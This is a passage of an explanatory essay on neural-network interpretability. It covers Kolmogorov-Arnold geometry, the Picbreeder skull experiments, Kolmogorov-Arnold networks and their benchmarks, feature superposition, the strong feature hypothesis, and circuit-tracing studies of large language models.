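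The minors also became more concentrated. Freedman and Mulligan measured this with a participation ratio, the sum of the minors' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If N minors are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is √N. For the sine product, it fell from 27.3 before training to 16.2 after, roughly as if the total had gone from being spread evenly over 740 sets of neurons to 260. It hardly changed for the linear function. A random rotation that mixed the neurons shrank the largest minors, so the pattern involved particular neurons and not just the layer as a whole.

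The target's difficulty seems to matter. When Freedman and Mulligan replaced sin(πx) with sin(λπx), the zero rows were noticeable for λ between about 0.7 and 1.2. Below this range the function is easy to learn, and above it the network has increasing trouble. The effect was strongest near the difficult end of the range, not where the network performed best.

The results above come from training on batches of 250 examples. When the networks instead processed all 1,000 examples at every step, the one trained on random values showed nearly the same pattern as the one trained on the sine product. The pattern is therefore harder to interpret, because it can appear without any regularity in the data. Freedman and Mulligan suggest that the first layer was transforming the inputs usefully but that the linear output layer was too weak to use the result.

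A follow-up, *Scale-Agnostic Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Neural Networks* (Vanherreweghe, Freedman and Adams, 2025), found the pattern in handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers. It was stronger in the first layer than in the second, and it appeared both in small patches of the image and among pixels far apart. Wider networks showed it more strongly, although all the networks reached about 98 per cent accuracy. Training on shifted copies of the digits reduced concentration by about 30 per cent. The paper leaves open whether the pattern helps learning or merely accompanies it.

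These networks do not contain Kolmogorov's decomposition. The widest had 256 neurons in each hidden layer, far fewer than the theorem's 1,569 terms. Each neuron also mixes the inputs before applying its nonlinear function, which the theorem's inner functions never do. Nearly all the zero rows in the main experiments came from neurons on the flat part of their activation function, so they can be described more simply. Some neurons are off for some inputs, and training on a suitable task changes which ones and how many.

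Even if the pattern were stronger, it would not be a decomposition into meaningful parts that anyone could label. Freedman and Mulligan describe it as a fine-scale texture and point out that slopes contain no information about large-scale structure. For example, we can't infer anything about what neuron 8 represents from the fact that it is locally constant at some point. The texture may still help someone to understand or speed up training, which is Freedman and Mulligan's aim.

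### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a vivid example of training that misses an orderly decomposition. Each network in the paper draws a picture by taking a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows what the network does for every pixel, and a picture of each hidden neuron's activity shows how the network builds up the final image.

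The orderly networks come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm made small changes to the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. Nobody set a target image, and over many generations one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the bred skull network as an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output.

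In the bred network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and changing another makes it wink, whereas in the trained network such changes distort the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's organisation a unified factored representation, because the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fracture as a difference that appears only under intervention.

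This is stronger evidence than any existence theorem provides. For the skull, researchers already have a small decomposition into recognisable parts. Gradient descent matched the same outputs using the same layers and activation functions, but it did not find those parts. So the existence of meaningful parts for a function does not guarantee that training will find them.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that pressure towards short descriptions would have been enough. The shortest network that draws a skull might have no separate control for the jaw, because drawing a single still picture doesn't require one.

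### How far the comparison reaches

The comparison is somewhat uneven. People chose the bred images, so their preference for symmetry and recognisable features influenced every step. The target was also the output of an orderly network, but nobody knows whether most functions that large models learn have an orderly mechanism. Each trained network was trained on every pixel of one picture, so it never had to generalise.

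The trained network might be orderly in a different basis, where combinations of neurons look tidy even though single neurons do not. Kumar and colleagues tried another basis and also changed the weights in random directions. The trained network's skull still broke up, while the bred network's skull still varied in meaningful ways. These results make a hidden order less likely, but the tests cover only some of the possible ways to recombine neurons.

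We also don't know which part of the breeding process mattered. The algorithm starts with tiny networks and gradually adds to them, which could by itself favour order. But Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which the same algorithm produced larger and more bloated networks than the originals when Picbreeder images were set as its targets. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with vision-language models. The resulting skull network changed more smoothly than one trained by gradient descent, but its weights did not neatly control features like the mouth or eyes. This is only one network, but we would expect this result if human choices supplied some of the human meaning.

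Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, examined the architecture instead. When they kept the bred network's sparse wiring and retrained the remaining weights, gradient descent produced partly symmetric neurons. They also started from a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made the rest more orderly. Three standard pruning methods did not produce this order at the same size. Order also peaked at a certain number of layers, which differed between pictures, and dropped quickly with more or fewer layers.

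Do and colleagues measured order by changing one weight at a time and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass. A weight that controls the jaw should pass, but so should one with no visible effect, which means the score partly measures robustness.

Gradient descent can also find more orderly networks if the loss rewards them. Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, trained a second network alongside the first. The second network compresses the first network's activations into a few numbers and reconstructs them from those numbers. Poor reconstruction increases the first network's loss. When the target image was a butterfly from Picbreeder, this method produced more symmetric neurons, though not with every random seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

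The same penalty also sped up grokking. On division modulo 97 with weight decay, the median time to solve new problems fell from 98,000 steps to 8,000 in the fastest version. Part of this benefit may depend little on the compressing network learning to recognize order. In some versions, a compressing network with fixed random weights also cut the time, to between 33,000 and 41,000 steps, perhaps because any narrow bottleneck discourages learning a separate solution for each problem.

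An orderly representation may also have practical benefits. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also co-wrote the original study, use |x| as an example. A network built to treat x and −x alike can set the slope on both sides with one weight. The researchers alternately trained networks on two slopes, using only positive inputs, then tested them on negative inputs. Networks with the symmetric design forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and Picbreeder networks had the same advantage with images. The benefit depends on the new data fitting the existing organisation, and a large enough change of slope could still break the symmetry.

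The evidence about large models is indirect. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could correctly add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for the two. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. Sheppard and colleagues cite a more recent finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. But they also cite orderly arrangements, such as the circle of weekdays and similar ones that researchers have found for colours and counts. They suggest that models may be more orderly on topics with plenty of training data and more fractured on topics with little.

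Behaviour alone cannot confirm this. A model may fail on chickens for reasons other than fracture, and the two skulls show that a network can produce perfect outputs with either kind of organisation. Repeating the comparison for a language model would require a second, orderly network with the same outputs, and no such pair is known.

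## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks as a test case

Researchers can build a network from simple parts instead of searching a trained network for them. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) uses only addition and one-variable functions, and it learns those functions from data. Freedman and Mulligan, who looked for traces of Kolmogorov's construction in ordinary networks, call their work the "flip side" of this approach. The fifth premise of the argument, that the network's mechanism follows the decomposition, is true of a KAN by design. Experiments with KANs can therefore test whether the parts are also few, simple and understandable.

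### Curves on the connections

In the KANs of Liu and colleagues, each connection, or edge, has its own learned curve instead of a weight, and the nodes only add:

yⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ).

A layer with n inputs and m outputs is therefore a table of nm one-variable functions. Liu and colleagues describe a network's shape by listing the number of nodes at each level. Kolmogorov's formula has the shape [n, 2n + 1, 1], with the inner functions in the first layer and the outer functions in the second.

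Each curve is a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces (usually cubics) that join smoothly at the points of a grid. On a grid of G intervals, a spline of degree k is a weighted sum of G + k bump-shaped functions, and training adjusts the weights. Each bump covers only a few intervals, so changing its weight alters the curve only there. Liu and colleagues also add a multiple of a fixed smooth function, SiLU, to every spline. To improve accuracy, they can fit splines on a finer grid to the learned curves and continue training. A KAN has roughly G + k times as many parameters as an ordinary network of the same shape, but they argue that it can usually be much narrower.

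"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" shows how to simplify a KAN using the function exp(sin(πx) + y²). The network starts with the shape [2, 5, 1], which has 15 learned curves, one per edge. During training, a penalty on the average size of each curve's output pushes unnecessary curves towards zero, and an entropy term favours concentrating the remaining activity in a few curves. Pruning then removes every hidden node whose incoming or outgoing curves are all negligible. This eliminates four of the five hidden nodes and leaves three curves.

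The last step is to replace the curves with formulas. A user who recognises a sine, a parabola and an exponential can name these functions, and the program fits c·f(ax + b) + d to each curve, where f is the named function. After some more training, the network's output is exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), which is the right answer.

### The bet on smooth and sparse functions

Liu and colleagues know that critics had dismissed Kolmogorov's theorem because its one-variable functions are so irregular. They reply that a network need not keep to the theorem's two layers and 2n + 1 terms, since extra layers can make smoother parts possible. For example,

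exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²))

has an obvious smooth decomposition in three layers, consisting of squares, sines and an exponential. It may have no smooth decomposition in two. They also expect most functions in science and daily life to be smooth and sparsely compositional. They compare this attitude to that of physicists, who often care more about typical cases than about the worst case.

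Their approximation theorem assumes that this bet has paid off. Suppose f has a decomposition into layers of one-variable functions, each with k + 1 continuous derivatives. Then for every grid size G, there are splines of degree k that can replace these functions with an error of at most

C·G^(−k−1+m).

Here m is the number of derivatives that the approximation must also match, and C does not depend on G. If only the values of f matter, m is 0, so with cubic splines the bound is C·G⁻⁴. Doubling the number of intervals makes the bound 16 times smaller, however many inputs f has. This is the basis for their claim that KANs can beat the curse of dimensionality.

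The proof replaces the functions with splines one layer at a time and adds up the errors. The proof does not show that a smooth decomposition exists, and by Vitushkin's result some functions have none. The constant C depends on the function and its decomposition, and therefore on the number of inputs. Liu and colleagues leave this dependence for future work. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the splines.

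In their experiments, the error of a [2, 1, 1] network on the example above fell roughly as G⁻³, although the median error fell more nearly as G⁻⁴. But when a [2, 5, 1] network was trained on 1,000 examples, its error on new examples began to rise once the grid had more than about 50 intervals. At about 67 intervals, the network has as many parameters as training examples.

### From velocities to knots

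The KAN that learned to multiply by the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²) had only two hidden nodes after pruning. Some other trained KANs were simpler than their designers expected. One example is the relativistic rule for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), where the speed of light is 1. Liu and colleagues needed five layers to build it by hand, but a trained and pruned KAN needed only two. They explain this with the formula

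(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v).

Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and rapidities add. Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who had never heard of rapidity might discover it from a KAN. However, their pruned network has two hidden nodes, and the rapidity formula needs only one, so the network may be using a different method. They acknowledge that such compact networks can be harder to interpret because the information is packed into less space than people are used to.

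Their main example from mathematics concerns knots, which are closed loops. Mathematicians describe a knot by invariants, quantities that stay the same when someone deforms the loop without cutting it. A team at DeepMind had trained an ordinary network to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others, and used the results to find and prove a new theorem. That network had about 300,000 parameters and was right 78.0 per cent of the time. A KAN with one hidden node and about 200 parameters was right 81.6 per cent of the time. But Liu and colleagues later added a note that another group had reached 80 per cent using an ordinary network with only 60 parameters, so the problem evidently did not need a large network of either kind.

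The KAN's curves did make it easy to see which inputs mattered. The signature depended mainly on three geometric measurements, μᵣ, μᵢ and λ. DeepMind's researchers had derived the expression

λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²),

which predicts the signature with 83.1 per cent accuracy. The most accurate formula from a KAN reached 84.0 per cent, but it nests sines, tangents and an arctangent inside exponentials and contains more than twenty fitted constants. The formula from the smallest KAN, which had no hidden nodes, reached only 62.6 per cent. When Liu and colleagues assumed that the answer was a ratio of polynomials, they obtained

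4.76λμᵣ/(3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²),

which is easy to read and 82.8 per cent accurate. The network was already built from one-variable functions, but it took a human guess about the form of the answer to get a formula like the mathematicians' own.

### How much of the theorem is left

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Liu and colleagues, a reviewer who posts as wecacuee called it a good paper but "more hype than substance". The reviewer made four criticisms:

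- Ordinary networks also have learnable activation functions, depending on what one counts as an activation function.
- The paper hardly uses the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, so the name is misleading.
- KANs are ordinary multilayer networks with splines as activation functions.
- KANs do not beat the curse of dimensionality, and if they did, ordinary networks would too.

The criticism of the name is largely right. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes KANs as inspired by the theorem rather than as exact versions of it. The theorem uses the same inner functions for every target, whereas a KAN learns new ones for each one. Kolmogorov's proof requires the addresses of different boxes to stay apart, and nothing in a KAN ensures this. A KAN can have any width and depth, and it has no single outer function that contains all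 the information about the target. Its curves are also smooth, and smooth inner functions cannot work for every target. Because of these differences, the theorem's guarantee does not carry over to KANs.

The reviewer is right that KANs are not the only networks that can avoid the curse of dimensionality. Poggio and colleagues had already proved that ordinary deep networks can avoid it if the target is a composition of functions with few inputs. When those functions have four derivatives, Poggio and colleagues' bound on the error falls as the inverse square of the number of parameters, while Liu and colleagues' bound falls as the inverse fourth power. The KAN bound is better because it relies on a stronger assumption, that each function in the composition has one input instead of two.

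Schoots and colleagues made the relationship with ordinary networks exact for KANs whose curves consist of straight segments. They convert these to and from ReLU networks, whose units replace negative numbers with zero. A curve through the origin with slope a₁ up to a positive point b and slope a₂ after it equals

a₁x + (a₂ − a₁)·max(0, x − b).

Each additional bend adds one more term of this kind, so a few ReLU units can reproduce any such curve. The resulting network is wide, but most of its possible connections are missing. For example, a KAN layer with ten inputs, ten outputs and five segments per curve becomes a layer of 500 units.

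The conversion from a ReLU network to a KAN is even simpler, because each edge needs only a straight line or a line with one bend. Schoots and colleagues suggest training an ordinary network and then converting it to a KAN to benefit from the KAN's greater interpretability. But the conversion works for any weights, including random ones, and anyone can read a line with one bend. If readable edges were enough to make a network understandable, every ReLU network would already be understandable.

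### Comparisons at equal budgets

Liu and colleagues often compared small KANs with ordinary networks of very different sizes. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) instead matched the networks by number of parameters or amount of arithmetic. Ordinary networks did better on six of eight general machine learning data sets, all eight image data sets and both audio data sets. KANs had a clear advantage only in fitting formulas. They did better on seven of eight formulas when the number of parameters was equal, but the two kinds of network performed about equally well when the amount of arithmetic was equal.

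Yu and colleagues then gave the ordinary networks spline activation functions, and the modified networks matched or beat the KANs on all eight formulas. The advantage therefore seems to come from the splines rather than from having a separate function on every edge. The eight formulas are special functions common in mathematics and physics, taken from Liu and colleagues' paper. Liu and colleagues did not expect these functions to have simple exact decompositions into one-variable functions, but they had already found small KANs that approximate them closely.

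Liu and colleagues had shown that a KAN could learn five separate peaks of a curve one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Yu and colleagues also tested for forgetting with handwritten digits, training networks on three groups of them, one group at a time. After the third group, the KANs classified none of the digits from the first two groups correctly, while a comparable ordinary network still classified 74 per cent of the first group and 65 per cent of the second correctly.

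Later comparisons of KANs with ordinary networks have had mixed results. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compared them on 12 classification data sets. The KANs had about 16 times as many parameters and took over 30 seconds to train, while the ordinary networks rarely took more than five. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best ordinary network was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, which was much smaller and faster to train. Noorizadegan and colleagues list many studies in which KANs matched or outperformed basic ordinary networks at fitting functions and solving differential equations, especially when the KANs used curves suited to the problem. They add that the results of studies designed to be fair often conflict.

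### 884,736 curves in a language model

The examples so far have few inputs, and people already had names for those inputs. Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, tested KANs on text. They replaced the ordinary neurons in each layer of a six-layer transformer with a KAN layer of 384 inputs and 384 outputs. That gives 147,456 curves per layer and 884,736 in total. They trained the model on 60,000 short exchanges written in the character of a fish.

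They reconstructed every curve. By their measure, 87.8 per cent were clearly nonlinear and only 0.4 per cent were inactive. They took the 50 most active curves in each layer and tried to fit each with one of six simple functions, such as a cubic or a sigmoid. The fit was very close for 93.3 per cent of them.

These curves had a grid of only two intervals. When Alves and Vicente trained the same model with finer grids, the curves became much harder to summarise:

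| Grid intervals | Error on held-out text | Variation captured by four shared shapes | Active curves that fit a simple function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 75% | 13.3% |

With two intervals, every curve is a combination of the same six functions: five spline bumps and SiLU. Four shapes are therefore bound to capture nearly all the variation, and they captured 99.9 per cent of it in an untrained model too. Training had some effect on how well simple functions fitted the curves, since they closely fitted only about 63 per cent of the untrained model's most active curves. But most of the apparent simplicity depended on the researchers' choice of grid.

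Removing the least active 20 to 25 per cent of the curves hardly affected the model's predictions, while removing curves at random did far more damage. However, Alves and Vicente could also remove a similar share of an ordinary network's neurons with little effect when they chose the neurons by activity.

They also compared architectures on a standard benchmark, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each of 59,875 pairs. They trained two ordinary designs and two KAN variants ten times each. The variants share functions across groups of units instead of using a separate spline for every edge. All four designs averaged between 62.4 and 63.1 per cent, where guessing gives 50. One KAN variant beat the plainer of the two ordinary networks by 0.7 percentage points, but that network came first on a supplementary test. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the original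 type of KAN, whose curves are the easiest to inspect, scored only about 59 per cent, compared with about 63 for the others. In single runs with about 286 million parameters, KAN variants also scored below an ordinary network. Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models.

Even a simple curve would explain little in the language model. In the network for exp(sin(πx) + y²), the inputs are x and y, so a sine-shaped curve has a clear role. In the language model, a curve turns one of the 384 numbers that represent a token into a contribution to another such number. We can plot the curve exactly, but we don't know what either axis represents, and the model adds 384 of these contributions to get each output. Alves and Vicente do not claim that their fitted functions are laws or that they have found circuits, which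 would require interventions.

Adler, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, report a more encouraging result. They trained a KAN transformer on simple stories, and it predicted text about as well as a GPT-2 model with more parameters. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from its activations and traced them back to polynomials on the KAN's edges. In a case study, they identified polynomials involved in processing sentiment and proposed changing them to alter the model's output. This is a promising way to connect polynomials with concepts, but the features come from the autoencoders, so they inherit the autoencoders' problems with consistency and random controls.

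### Requiring every part to be a formula

Replacing curves with formulas is also less reliable than the first example suggests. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, 2026) criticise the usual method of fitting a formula to each curve separately. Different functions can look almost the same over the range of the data. For example, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.01 between −1 and 1, but at x = 5 they are about −0.96 and −15.8. A small change in the random seed or the grid can therefore lead to a different formula for the same data. A slightly wrong choice on one edge also changes the inputs to later edges.

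Sovrano and colleagues instead try each candidate function inside the whole network, retrain briefly and keep the one that gives the lowest overall error. On formulas from physics, this reduced the median error across different settings by up to 99.8 per cent, and the resulting formulas were generally more consistent. So the best description of a curve depends on the rest of the network, even when the curve is easy to plot.

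Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, start from the complaint that a deep KAN, once written out as a formula, can be "as opaque as that of a standard MLP", meaning an ordinary multilayer network. Their design includes a library of familiar functions, such as x², sin x and eˣ. Each unit begins with a mixture of these, and training gradually forces it to choose one. Other gates remove units that the network doesn't need. In the end, each remaining unit computes

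A·f(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b) + B,

where h₁, …, hₙ are the outputs of the previous layer and f is the chosen function. In their tests, the method recovered the correct terms of known equations, including equations for systems that change over time.

Apart from the final scaling by A and B, this unit is an ordinary neuron with an activation function chosen from a list. To get short formulas, Faroughi and colleagues gave up the separate function for each input, which KANs had taken from Kolmogorov's theorem. The parts are readable because people chose a library of functions they already understood. Faroughi and colleagues also caution that their method does not fully solve the problem of predicting reliably outside the range of the training data.

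## From simple parts to parts people understand

The argument's sixth premise, that people can understand the parts, needs its own support because ordinary trained networks are not given a library of familiar functions. Showing that the parts are mathematically simple is not enough, since a chess program and a payroll program can run on identical logic gates.

Parts can also make sense to people without being simple. Small children learn what a dog is, but nobody has written a short formula that picks out dogs in photographs. Researchers who want understandable parts therefore mostly look for features. Another existence theorem is one reason to expect a great many features.

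### Room for seventy billion directions

Feature superposition requires a space of d dimensions to hold far more than d directions that barely overlap. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap and is 0 when they are perpendicular. For small ε, the space can hold about exp(dε²/4) directions with the cosine between any two at most ε in absolute value.

The proof picks the directions by tossing coins. Each vector has d entries, and each entry is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so every vector has length 1. The cosine between two of these vectors is a sum of d terms, each equally likely to be 1/d or −1/d. The terms mostly cancel, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

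P(|cosine| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−dε²/2).

N vectors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair overlaps too much is no greater than the sum of the chances for all the pairs, which is known as the union bound. That sum is less than

N²·exp(−dε²/2),

which equals 1 when N = exp(dε²/4). With that many vectors the chance of failure is below 1, so some sequence of coin tosses must succeed.

For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 25, and e²⁵ is about 7 × 10¹⁰. Seventy billion directions can therefore fit in 10,000 dimensions with every pair at least 84 degrees apart. Large sets like this are also easy to find, because ten billion randomly chosen vectors will all be at least that far apart more than 98 per cent of the time. But the number of directions depends heavily on ε and d. With ε = 0.05, the formula guarantees only about 500 directions, fewer than the 10,000 perpendicular ones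 that the space already contains. With ε = 0.1 and 768 dimensions, it guarantees about seven.

The proof doesn't involve a network. A trained network can hold as many directions as a random one of the same width, so the theorem is no evidence that training uses all of them. The proof chooses its directions by coin tosses, so they don't represent anything a person could name.

How many nearly orthogonal directions a network could use for features depends on how many features are active together. Suppose 100 random directions in 10,000 dimensions are active at equal strength. A reading along an inactive direction will typically be wrong by √(100/10,000), or 0.1, of that strength, which a network could tolerate. In the worst case, though, ten active directions that each overlap the inactive one by 0.1 add up to 1, and an absent feature looks fully present. Whether this happens depends on the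 data and on what the network has learned. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary-learning methods, such as sparse autoencoders, can recover interpretable features even without feature superposition, so finding such features does not show that a network uses superposition.

A long list of directions can also be a worse explanation than the thing it explains. Suppose a layer multiplies every vector in a plane by 5, so a matrix with four numbers describes it completely. Suppose also that the network uses the plane for three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If we describe the layer as three parts that each multiply by 5 along one feature's direction, the parts together multiply by 7.5, because the directions overlap. Shrinking the parts brings the total back to 5, but each part then multiplies its own feature by only 3.3.

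If the plane had a hundred million features, the list would contain a hundred million angles to describe a matrix that has only four numbers. Judged by description length, such a list is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of something else, such as the activations that pass through the layer.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith separates several claims that researchers often conflate. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some or many features as directions. The strong version is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Monosemanticity is the separate assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation.

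If the strong version and monosemanticity are both true, a large enough catalogue of features completely describes the network. Smith calls this the strong feature hypothesis. Some AI safety proposals rely on it because they involve listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. Smith thinks the weak hypothesis is well supported but the strong one is not. Barez and colleagues similarly describe linear representation as a useful approximation in some settings.

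Smith's main example against monosemanticity is the counter in a loop. Suppose a program squares a number by repeated addition. To square 7, it adds 7 to a running total seven times, and a counter records how many additions it has done. If a network worked this way and had a direction for "the counter is at 3", a researcher might collect the inputs that activate it. These would be all the whole numbers from 3 upwards, because squaring any of them involves a third addition. The researcher might then label the direction "numbers of at least 3" and miss its purpose, which would be clear at once to anyone who knew the program.

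Researchers who name directions from the texts that activate them most could easily miss parts like this. Smith found a milder version of this problem in small Pythia models. Some features helped the model track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that activated them most suggested something more specific. On this view, a feature's meaning is how the network uses it, which can vary from one circuit to another.

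A longer catalogue may not help. If a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, a sparse autoencoder with plenty of capacity might instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Each would be easy to name, but the catalogue wouldn't show that the model represents colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could learn one direction for every example in its data.

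The strong linear hypothesis has a different weakness, which is that a system can contain knowledge that no particular part of it represents. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search many moves deep gave better results for that move than for the others. The reason for the choice may exist only in the search as a whole, with no feature that represents it. Similarly, a network could move knights correctly using many small rules of thumb, without a feature for how knights move.

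These arguments show that the strong feature hypothesis could fail, but not how often it does. How much a failure would matter depends on what a researcher is trying to do. Finding one telling feature may be enough to detect a worrying behaviour in a model. But to guarantee that the model has no such behaviour, the researcher would need to know that the catalogue of features omits nothing important.

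### Nameable parts in large models

The best evidence that people can understand parts of large models comes from experiments in which researchers change those parts and predict the result. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such experiments. They train sparsely active features to replace a language model's neurons, and each feature can send output to all later layers. For a given prompt, they then graph how the active features influence one another and the next word.

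In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. Their introductory example is the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They labelled the features and sorted them into groups before running any tests. Inhibiting the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento.

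Another test used rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The intervention worked only at the line break, where those features were active. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end, so the result did not simply confirm their expectations.

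These results are much stronger evidence than a high interpretability score, because the labels predicted specific changes in what the model wrote. Sparse autoencoders can achieve high interpretability scores even on random networks. But some of the checks are weaker than they look, because in the early layers, the way Lindsey and colleagues intervene guarantees that some effects between features will match the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

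The methods also leave a lot unexplained:

- Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and found features for planned words in about half of the poems.
- In an 18-layer model, the largest replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had chosen prompts where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident.
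- To match the original exactly on one prompt, they have to add error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, so the graph does not explain why the model moved information from one position to another.
- Pruning typically removes nine tenths of a graph's nodes and a fifth of the behaviour it explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

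Lindsey and colleagues' most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even for simple prompts. Their short accounts of Dallas and the rabbit summarize much larger graphs. A smaller graph may be enough for a single input. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small subgraph, mostly from early layers, can reproduce a model's probabilities for the most likely next words. A small subgraph is easier to study, but researchers still have to interpret its nodes.

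Researchers have also found something close to Smith's counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to compute how many characters the line already contains, how many are left, and whether the next word fits, but its input is tokens, which do not come with character counts.

Ten features track the number of characters in the line, each active over a range such as 35 to 55. Gurnee and colleagues found a simpler description, in which the model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation in these averages. Attention heads rotate the curve to align it with a similar curve for the line width, which shows how close the end of the line is. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect only where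 the next token was a line break. Changing the count represented in those dimensions changed where the model broke the line.

This partly answers Smith. The number of characters remaining is a variable inside a procedure, and people can understand it, but they came to understand it by working out the procedure. Gurnee and colleagues also say dictionary features impose a "complexity tax" because they break one curve into many pieces. Each of the ten features has a reasonable label, but the curve is a better explanation than the ten labels together.

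*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a study presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, tracked how such a curve developed in a small transformer. Early in training, deleting the dimensions for the character count made no difference. The curve then emerged suddenly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately, and its influence on the predictions grew.

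Sparse autoencoders find directions first and leave the naming until later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that builds the names in. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the activations h affects the model's final activations, at the same position and later ones, and averages this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J. If W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

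scores = W·J·h

gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that h tends to make the model say, now or later.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, this method picked out "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The formula assigns words to any activations, so the words alone are weak evidence. Better evidence comes from suppressing these word-linked representations, after which models still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning.

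However, most of the models' features lie outside this word-linked set. The readings were also mostly unintelligible in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic method misses concepts that take more than one token to write. The experiments therefore support Smith's weak hypothesis. Some important parts of large models have names, but nobody has found names for much of their processing.

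### A terabyte and a paragraph

In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should not expect much more than this. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which have huge numbers of weakly interacting components. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often cannot explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space over another.

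Their strongest argument compares the size of a model with the size of an explanation. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same thing. Leaving rare cases out of the summary doesn't solve the problem, because the risks are often in those cases.

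Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, describing the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of components in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that seemed to perform one task. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and DeepMind made them a lower priority.

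The argument about size holds for complete explanations, for the same reason that a short formula cannot describe a typical function. It doesn't rule out short explanations of particular behaviours. An engineer can explain in a paragraph why a program with millions of lines crashed, because most of those lines had nothing to do with the crash. The account of Dallas, Texas and Austin is a short explanation of this kind. An explanation of a whole model could also be long but well organised, so that people could consult it like a technical manual without holding it all in mind.

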